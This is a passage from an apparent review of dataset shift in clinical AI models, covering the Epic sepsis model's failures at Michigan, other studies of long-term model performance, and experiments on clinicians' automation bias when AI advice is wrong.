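Only 16 of the 128 combinations involved a hospital, and these predicted waiting times rather than disease. Overall, 91% of combinations got worse and 11 or 12 did not, so the share of hospital combinations that got worse could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all. Vela and colleagues also don't say how much the error had to increase for a combination to count as worse. Squared error on a waiting time measures neither discrimination nor calibration, so the 91% can't be compared directly with the results for clinical models.

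Xiong and colleagues nevertheless cite the study and the MIMIC-IV study to support the claim that "most clinical AI models" become substantially less effective within years of deployment, but neither study shows this.

Models can age very differently on the same data. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, while a simple regression model stayed accurate for years. A model of patient waiting times kept almost the same error for several years, even though waiting times gradually fell. A hospital therefore can't use a model's age alone, or how much the data have changed, to decide when to replace it.

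### Models that kept their discrimination

Studies that follow clinical models over several years have mixed results, but discrimination often lasts longer than calibration. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which seven models for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, kept their discrimination over nine years but lost calibration. Models that predicted death within 30 days among hospital patients also lost calibration.

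Under van Amsterdam's theory, a model that predicts a later outcome should stay calibrated if only the mix of patients changes. The kidney models lost calibration, so something else had probably changed too. According to the study, the drift came from changes in how common the condition was and in how the inputs were related to it. A model whose discrimination has held may need only recalibration.

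Guan and colleagues also describe four models that predict death in hospital, which researchers tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, though their performance gradually declined. Tests on British data from 2012 to 2019 found strong evidence that five models for predicting the risks of heart surgery got worse.

The most detailed evidence of stability comes from two German hospitals. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built separate models at each hospital for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury. They trained the models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. None of the six models showed a significant difference in AUROC between years. For example, the kidney model at one hospital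 had an AUROC of 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic, whereas they did at the University of Michigan.

Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. To see whether these shifts mattered for decisions, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues compared the models' net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, with the false alerts weighted according to how many clinicians would accept for each correct one. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest.

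These results may not apply to every hospital. The models were tested on at most four years of new patients, and eight of the twelve authors worked for Dedalus, a company that sells hospital software. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that nothing changed, especially for sepsis and delirium, which affected only about 1 to 2% of patients. It may well have helped that, before training, the developers removed inputs that clinicians on the team had identified as having suspiciously strong links to the outcome, such as tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients.

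Changes in how hospitals code diagnoses may also explain the calibration shifts. The study identified sepsis and delirium from discharge diagnosis codes, but kidney injury from standard clinical criteria. If coding habits changed, the predicted risks for sepsis and delirium would no longer match the recorded outcomes, even if the models predicted the conditions themselves as well as before. The study doesn't establish whether this happened. Kidney injury was also much more common, at 16 to 23% of patients, which makes its calibration easier to measure.

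## Observation of models in use: what failed and who noticed

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software used by more than half of American hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. It failed in two ways at the University of Michigan. Nurses noticed the first failure within weeks, but researchers found the second only by comparing the scores with patients' outcomes.

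### Too many alerts in April 2020

Michigan stopped its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The hospital's AI governance committee made the decision, and its chair co-wrote the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The letter calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

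Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' impression matched the number of alerts. For eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, 9 to 10% of patients set off an alert each day. The share rose to 11%, 15% and 21% in the next three weeks. Over the same period, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363.

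The share of patients setting off alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, leaving fewer of the healthier patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The remaining patients must also have been setting off more alerts than before, presumably because many of them had COVID-19 or were sicker than usual.

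Those alerts may have been accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. As with any label shift, an increase in sepsis alone would have produced more alerts and made a larger share of them correct. The nurses' reports are therefore good evidence that there were more alerts than staff could handle. The letter's claim that the model had also become less accurate is plausible, but nobody has shown it with data from that month.

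The nurses could easily notice the rise because they could count alerts without waiting for a diagnosis. On a full ward of 30 patients, an increase from 9% to 21% means about six alerts a day instead of three. The change was less noticeable at other hospitals. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger ones, but the smaller ones varied more.

### The cases the model was already missing

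The second failure predated the pandemic. A team led by Karandeep Singh at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The team published the results in June 2021, more than a year after the hospital had stopped the alerts. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It gave alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

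Singh explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh's team used a definition closer to the official American one and excluded the model's scores after a clinician had intervened.

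The model's inputs made this worse. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) notes that orders for antimicrobial drugs seem to have counted towards the score. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore set off the alert, by which time it was too late to be much use.

On the ward, this fault may even have made the model look better, because an alert for a patient whom the doctor is already treating for sepsis looks correct. The missed cases were also easy to overlook, because doctors were finding most of the patients themselves. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7%) were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor who has just diagnosed sepsis has little reason to check whether the software raised an alert.

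*Beyond One-Time Validation* describes the poor results as "institutional shift", a mismatch between hospitals, and treats the pandemic as a separate shift. It seems more accurate to call the problem a fault that was present from the start. Differences between hospitals may well have contributed, but Singh's explanation doesn't require them. A model trained to predict when doctors will act would probably also have performed poorly at the hospitals where Epic built it, if someone had tested it there on patients whose condition doctors had not yet recognised.

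A monitoring program that compares this year's inputs, scores or accuracy with last year's can detect a shift, but it will not flag a model that has missed two-thirds of cases every year since installation. Nurses have the same difficulty, because if seven out of eight alerts have always been false, they have no change to report.

### What happened to the Epic model afterwards

Michigan later turned the alerts back on. It used the original version to alert staff until November 2024, when it moved to a new one.

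The original version of the Epic sepsis model used the same coefficients in every hospital, but its measured performance varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Some of that range will come from researchers defining sepsis differently, and some comes from differences between the hospitals' patients. A comparison of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where there were more cases of sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

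Asked about false alarms, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that customers had been able to tailor the model to their own practice (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). If that means raising the threshold, the model would produce fewer false alarms but miss even more cases.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both suspected infection and failing organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, with the original version running silently on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was better at every site. With the threshold set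 to catch 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of its alerts were correct, about twice the original's share.

To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, and the only sign on the wards would have been a welcome drop in alerts.

Even this careful study leaves out some of the patients a hospital would most want to know about. It counts patients as having sepsis only if staff ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so it misses cases that nobody suspected. The model also has no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model had a reliable score, and Wong and colleagues excluded them from the accuracy figures. The study covers only the period just after installation, so it can't show how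 well the new version will perform over time. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Rebuilding the sepsis models on a decade of records

Reporters at the health news site STAT worked with researchers at MIT to investigate how a model with fixed coefficients, like the original version, ages. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) could not get the commercial models, so they built their own from the published lists of inputs, as described in *AI Gone Astray*, the technical supplement to the STAT article. One set of models used the inputs of Epic's model, which include vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and diagnosis codes for chronic illnesses. The other used the inputs of a model by the company Dascena, which are six vital signs and the patient's age.

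They trained the models on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 at a Boston hospital, the one whose records Nestor and colleagues and Fernández-Narro and colleagues had also used. They then tested each model on later patients. The table gives the AUROC for predicting sepsis six hours ahead:

| Inputs and type of model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
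| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

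The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up barely better than chance. In October 2015 the hospital had moved to the tenth edition of the diagnosis codes, which was not in the network's training data. The network may therefore have processed a patient whose heart failure was recorded under a new code as if the patient did not have heart failure. When Yang and colleagues retrained the network without the codes, its loss shrank from 0.20 to 0.045.

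They conclude that the new codes were a major cause of the decline. That is true of the neural network but not of the logistic regression, which lost 0.08 with or without the codes. Epic's original version was also a form of logistic regression, so the logistic regression's smaller decline is probably the better guide, though a rough one, to how the performance of Epic's version would have changed over time.

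Every model in the table also got worse between the last two periods, including those that used no codes. Yang and colleagues found a likely reason in doctors' sampling habits. Over the decade, staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only when doctors order antibiotics and samples together, so when doctors sample later, the label records a later start of sepsis. Clinicians the team interviewed suggested that the hospital's new acquisitions and partnerships had brought in different patients and changed its practices.

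No hospital used these models, so the experiment can't show whether staff would have noticed the decline. A real hospital might also have retrained its model in the meantime. The result for diagnosis codes is not fully independent evidence, because Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied the same change of codes at the same hospital.

### Four systems that nobody altered

Evidence from systems in use is rarer. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after installation. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours, System B predicts sepsis, System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time.

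| System | AUROC before installation | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope before installation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope below 1 means that the model's predictions exaggerate the differences in risk between patients. Analysts usually calculate the slope on the log-odds scale, where a slope of 0.71 means that if patients with a predicted risk of 10% really have a 10% risk, patients with a predicted risk of 50% have a risk of about 35%.

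The ward team using System A works from a list of patients whose risk is above a threshold. The fall in AUROC means that the model ranks the wrong patient higher in four more of every 100 pairs, where each pair is one patient who will need intensive care and one who won't. The sickest patients would mostly still be near the top of the list. A nurse would be very unlikely to notice the four extra errors, or to notice that a patient marked 50% should have been marked 35%.

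In the first three months, the average calibration slope across the four systems dropped by 0.08, while the average AUROC dropped by only 0.01. System D fits this pattern less well, since its AUROC eventually fell by 0.07, the most of any system, while its calibration declined the least.

Kopanitsa then compared the calibration slope over time with several things a hospital could track. In System A, the slope was lower when more inputs were missing (a standardised coefficient of −0.42) and when data arrived later (−0.35). Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with it (−0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero). The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms staff had not yet completed. The other systems were broadly similar, although in System D the slope was most strongly associated with changes in which inputs were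 available.

For Systems A and B, Kopanitsa also looked at how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. These rates had almost no association with calibration either (−0.07 and −0.06, again with intervals that included zero). This is a small piece of direct evidence that clinicians' ordinary responses to a model don't reveal drift in its risk estimates.

The study has one author and covers one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so others can't easily check the results. The associations also don't establish causes. With roughly two dozen monthly readings per system, any two quantities that drift steadily will appear to be related. If staff record vital signs with growing delays while patients' treatment also changes, an analyst could mistake the effects of the treatment for effects of the late data.

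Kopanitsa excluded any system that the organisation had retrained or whose threshold it had changed, so a system whose failure staff had noticed and corrected would not be in the study. The four included systems therefore show how models can decline when nobody intervenes, but not how often someone intervenes. Kopanitsa also did not measure whether clinicians came to trust the systems less.

### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

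*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Rodman and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for recording every use of medical AI, describes a case in which automatic monitoring detected a change in one of a model's inputs before anyone noticed it. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses the model, which has 48 inputs, to predict which patients with chronic illnesses are likely to be admitted to hospital within a year. Nurses contact the patients every six months to two years, depending on their risk.

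In March 2023 Clalit switched all its laboratories to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. The model uses each patient's most recent LDH result, so the inputs changed gradually as patients came in for new tests. In mid-2023 a program that monitored the distribution of each input flagged LDH, and an investigation traced the change to the kit.

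Clalit decided centrally to switch to the new kit, so somebody there had known about it from the beginning. If the laboratory had told the model's owners in March, they could have checked the model before the first new result arrived.

The effect on patients' risk estimates was small. Noori and colleagues ran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months without correction, nearly 10% of patients would have had an estimate that was off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% would have had one off by more than a full point. Noori and colleagues call errors of this kind clinically meaningful, and say that a change in a more important input could have had a dramatic effect. They compared the model only with a corrected version of itself, not with actual hospital admissions, so the case shows that monitoring can catch a change in the inputs, but not that it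 prevented a loss of accuracy.

No nurse could have detected this from the patients. A nurse might follow up a patient a few months earlier or later than the corrected model would have advised, but would have no other date to compare with.

### Who noticed each failure

| Failure | Cause | When it came to light | Who or what revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model, surge in alerts | The pandemic | Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission | Nurses |
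| Epic model, two-thirds of cases missed | Faults present from the start | June 2021, in patients from 2018 and 2019 | Researchers comparing scores with outcomes |
| Kopanitsa's four systems, wrong risk estimates | Possibly missing and late data | After 18 to 24 months of use, though measurable within three | A researcher comparing scores with outcomes |
| Clalit's model, altered LDH input | A new laboratory kit | A few months after the switch | Automatic monitoring of inputs |
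| Rebuilt sepsis models, lower AUROC | New diagnosis codes and later sampling | 2022, more than six years after the change of codes | Researchers and a journalist (no hospital used the models) |

Clinicians discovered only the failure that gave them more work. These few cases are not a representative sample, because a hospital that fixes a model after a nurse's complaint may never publish anything about it, and undiscovered failures can't be reported. But the cases are consistent with what one would expect given how few patients each doctor sees. An extra alert interrupts someone, while a missed case or a predicted risk of 50% that should be 35% does not.

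However, staff don't always notice false alarms. In Kassakian and colleagues' Oregon study, the rule-based alert went from firing about 7 times a day to 13 or more across the whole hospital, and nobody reported the increase. In the 24 hospitals with the Epic model, the average per hospital rose from about 40 alerts a day to 57, while the number of patients fell sharply. The proportional increase was smaller than in Oregon, but the burden on each ward was much greater. Staff seem to notice a heavier workload more than a lower share of correct alerts.

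This would also explain why they can live for years with an alert that is usually wrong.

A later version of the paper by Noori and colleagues adds several cases in which researchers kept a record of each prediction. In New York, a model predicted which patients would miss their appointments. During severe weather, more patients stayed away, and the model's AUROC fell, meaning it became worse at telling which patients would come. Front desk staff could see the weather and the absences, but researchers needed the records of nearly three million predictions to show the model's decline.

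In an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, a model for predicting circulatory and respiratory failure appeared to be less accurate for women than for men. The difference is uncertain because the records covered only 212 admissions. Staff would be very unlikely to notice such a difference, because every nurse would see some correct and some incorrect alerts for patients of both sexes.

The Bern team also avoided one likely failure. The hospital had replaced its data-management system in 2024, much as the Boston hospital had done in 2008. Before staff saw any alerts, the researchers remapped the inputs, tested the models on patients from the new system and then ran them silently for a short period.

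Clinicians can contribute more when someone asks them about particular alerts. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used signals from a finger sensor to detect severe tetanus in 15 patients. A doctor who was not treating the patients reviewed the alerts during the day and recorded a reason for each. One reason was that the patient was already recovering. Most of the patients in the training data had been recorded only during their first five days in hospital, so the model had been trained on little data from recovery. A count of false alerts would have revealed a problem, but the doctor's notes also pointed to this gap in the data. The notes covered only patients who set off an alert, because the system kept no record of the others for the doctor to review.

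## Experiments: what clinicians do when the AI is wrong

A clinician who can't tell that a model has become less accurate may still protect patients by rejecting individual wrong answers. If clinicians did that reliably, dataset shift would do much less harm. Experimenters can measure this ability because they know which answers are wrong, and they often introduced the errors deliberately.

### Deliberately wrong advice

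The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. The researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

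Each participant was meant to assess two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. The biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, much as real models rely on shortcuts. About half the participants also saw image explanations that highlighted what the model had used.

| Help from AI | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) | 95% confidence interval |
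|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Without explanations, the biased models did about four times as much harm as the standard ones did good. The trial didn't test other mixtures of good and bad predictions, but if clinicians responded to them in the same way, a model that was biased for a fifth of its patients would have no net benefit. Dataset shift often affects only some patients, so clinicians using a model could do no better than they would without it, even if it was still right about most patients.

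Also in 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the system's accuracy suddenly dropped from 100% to 70%.

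In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 20 radiology residents (doctors in training). The residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a cancer risk presented as an AI estimate, and recommended what to do next. About half of the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

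| Participants | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

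Experience helped in both experiments, but only the advanced residents were almost unaffected by wrong AI advice. Their task was easier in one respect, because they read a description of what the scan showed and could compare it directly with the stated risk. The radiologists had to find the abnormality themselves, so a wrong suggestion could affect both where they looked and what they concluded.

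The early-stage residents were somewhat suspicious of the AI's wrong estimates but often followed them anyway. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong. For cancers, they chose the right management 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong.

Not every error in the mammography study would have changed a patient's treatment, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same follow-up. The table also compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of correct suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones.

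### Errors the models made by themselves

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

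Clinicians are already unlikely to discover the cases a model misses, and the result suggests that using the model also makes them worse at catching those cases. The readers always used the AI in the later round, so another change between the rounds could have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain all of the 32-point drop.

Eye-tracking showed that, with AI, the readers' gaze settled slightly less often on images of the missed cancers (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). This looks like complacency, the lapse in watchfulness that AHRQ warns about. But the differences seem too small to explain the whole loss of sensitivity, so automation bias, in which a reader may look carefully and still defer to the machine, presumably played a part too.

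By contrast, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked. The tool shows a suspicion score with each mark, and a score as low as 10% may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried.

Inexperienced readers may be less able to dismiss a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with nine readers, the AI marked nonexistent bulges in brain arteries. Inexperienced readers rated the affected scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

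One experiment included a real external-validation failure. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, trained a model on a public collection of 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. The model did well on its own test set but was right about only 12 of 21 randomly chosen examinations from an Australian hospital. It gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence.

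Rainey and colleagues then showed 40 radiographers and 54 students three of these examinations each, without revealing the correct answers. The participants first judged each examination without the AI's help, then saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the model, and finally saw the model's diagnosis.

| | Accuracy before any AI output | Accuracy after the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
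| Examinations the AI got right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Examinations the AI got wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |

Wrong advice did less damage here than in the other experiments, and only the gain from correct advice was statistically significant. Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. But many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, unlike in normal practice, and unaided accuracy was close to chance.

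Participants' trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell by 0.7 points in both groups after three examinations. Nobody used a good model for comparison, so this fall does not show that they had detected a poor one. Trust can also fall for other reasons. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 laboratory experiment outside medicine, trust fell in both groups and did not follow the automation's changing reliability.

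### Giving correct advice too little weight

Clinicians also reject correct advice. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, the diagnosis was a yes-or-no question, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was right must have disagreed with it. That happened in about 37% of answers.

Agarwal and colleagues studied this error in more detail. Their 227 radiologists read ordinary chest X-rays with a model's unaltered predictions, rather than a set of selected mistakes. AI assistance did not improve their average performance, even though the model was more accurate than most of them. They hadn't ignored the model, since the gap between their probabilities and the model's shrank by 18% with assistance.

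The average combines gains and losses that roughly cancel. Assistance helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the model's prediction was in the middle of the range. Assistance also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

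log(final odds) = b · log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d · log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader has b = d = 1. If b is greater than d, the reader gives the AI too much weight, which the paper defines as automation bias. If b is less than d, the reader gives it too little, which the paper calls automation neglect. The likelihood ratio should also count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading.

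In the version that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight, as well as treating its prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist puts the risk at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6 when taken alone. A reader who treated it as independent and gave it full weight would arrive at odds of 1.5, or 60%. With b = 0.5 the factor is √6, or 2.45, and the answer is 38%. But if most of what the AI found was already in the radiologist's reading, the correct factor might be only 2, which gives 33%. The radiologist has underweighted the AI and still moved too far towards it. (The numbers are invented to show the mechanism.)

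Clinicians can be too sceptical of a model on average and still make particular errors by following it, which helps to reconcile the null result with the experiments on wrong advice.

Clinicians who habitually underweight AI advice have some protection against dataset shift, because less of the model's error reaches their final decisions. But they also benefit less from the model while it works well.

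### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations made little difference in the Michigan trial, even though they showed the biased model's bad reasons, which clinicians might have recognised. Clinicians who saw explanations with the biased model's predictions did 2.3 points better than those who saw the predictions alone, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The explanations may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up the whole loss caused by the biased model. Jabbour, one of the researchers, said that better explanation tools were still needed.

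Part of the difficulty may be that a heatmap shows which area of an X-ray influenced a model's diagnosis, but not what the diagnosis was. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps alone lowered participants' accuracy on abnormal examinations from 66% to 58%, but accuracy rose to 72% once they saw the model's diagnosis.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Benefits appeared in 38 of the 53. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats increased users' mental workload or led them to rely too much on the AI. The two groups overlap, so these counts don't show whether explanations help on balance, though they suggest that the answer depends on the design.

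A warning that a patient differs from those in the development data addresses dataset shift more directly. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw a confidence score based on how closely an input resembled the training data. The score helped them decide when to trust the model, and with practice they got better at recognising unfamiliar inputs themselves. They learned most with images and least with recordings of movement, which are harder for people to interpret.

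The results concern trust and recognition, though, not whether anyone made better diagnoses. A score calculated from the inputs also can't detect a pure concept shift, and in that case a high score would encourage users to trust a model that had become wrong.

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which all the doctors had AI training. One group received some erroneous advice from a language model, and the other received only error-free advice. Sánchez (2026) reports in a review of such evidence, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that the erroneous advice still misled the doctors who received it. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, it can't show whether they would have done worse. Training in the clinical task itself has stronger support, since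 the advanced residents and the very experienced readers were much better at resisting wrong advice.

### Deciding first, and keeping the skill to decide

Another idea is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, who classified recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it.

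Deciding first did not improve the final answers overall. When the AI was at its worst, those who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and with 24 people in each group, the result may not replicate. But Rainey and colleagues' participants had also decided first, and some still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

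Schlicker and colleagues suggest that deciding first might be worthwhile for a different reason, which is that it could keep diagnostic skills in use. The main evidence that routine AI use erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards.

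That is a fall of about a fifth, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the patients or the pace of work could have changed over the same period. Sánchez cautions that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effect is. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use.

If the loss of skill is real, it would make dataset shift both harder to notice and more harmful. Clinicians can only spot a suspicious disagreement with the model by forming their own opinion, and that opinion is less reliable if their skills have declined.

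### From single errors to falling accuracy

In most of these experiments, 30 to 50% of the advice was wrong or came from a biased model. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a model that was visibly this bad, so the experiments resemble the aftermath of a severe shift more than the early stages of a mild one.

The design of these experiments could bias the results in either direction. The high error rates may have made participants more wary, in which case clinicians who see one mistake a month would be even more likely to accept it. Time pressure also makes automation bias worse, according to AHRQ, and the participants had no patients waiting. But researchers sometimes made the errors implausibly large or withheld information that clinicians would normally have. A doctor who can examine the patient may catch a mistake that someone who has only one image can't.

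Even so, the results give a rough idea of how a shift would affect patients. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, so that it misses 40 of every 100 cases instead of 20. If clinicians accept every correct alert and catch 39% of the cases the model misses, as the Nottingham readers did, the number missed by both rises from about 12 to 24. If they instead catch 71%, their unaided rate, it rises from about 6 to 12. The number doubles in both scenarios because the model misses twice as many cases and clinicians still catch the same share of them.

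To compensate, clinicians would have to notice the model getting worse and become more watchful. In an experiment built around this, Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then presented 40 recordings in four blocks of ten and lowered the AI's accuracy from block to block.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
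| First | 90% | 81% |
| Second | 60% | higher than the AI's, but lower than unaided |
| Third | 50% | higher than the AI's, but lower than unaided |
| Fourth | 0% | 58% |

In the first block the participants did worse than the AI, so they must have rejected some correct advice. In the last block all the advice was wrong, and they still agreed with about 42% of it. The recordings had not become harder, because unaided accuracy didn't decline among participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer.

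Only 6 of the 48 reported the decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI, which was always wrong, fell only from 3.4 to 3.0, the neutral midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale.

The clues were much stronger than those a typical dataset shift would give a clinician. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly unaided, and makes errors independently of the AI. The doctor would expect to disagree with the AI about 3 times in the first block, 4 or 5 times in the second, 5 times in the third and 7 or 8 times in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the heart sound also didn't match the recording. A doctor on a ward would see a far smaller rise in disagreements, spread over months and mixed with other work.

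The experiment had no group whose AI stayed at 90%, so it can't show how many people would have reported a decline when there was none. The decline also took place in one sitting, so participants had no time to discuss the AI with colleagues or learn what happened to a patient. A clinician with an explicit duty to watch for malfunctions might do better. No experiment seems to have followed clinicians through a decline lasting months, and most of the studies Strong and colleagues reviewed measured short-term performance on a task.

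### Changing accuracy outside medicine

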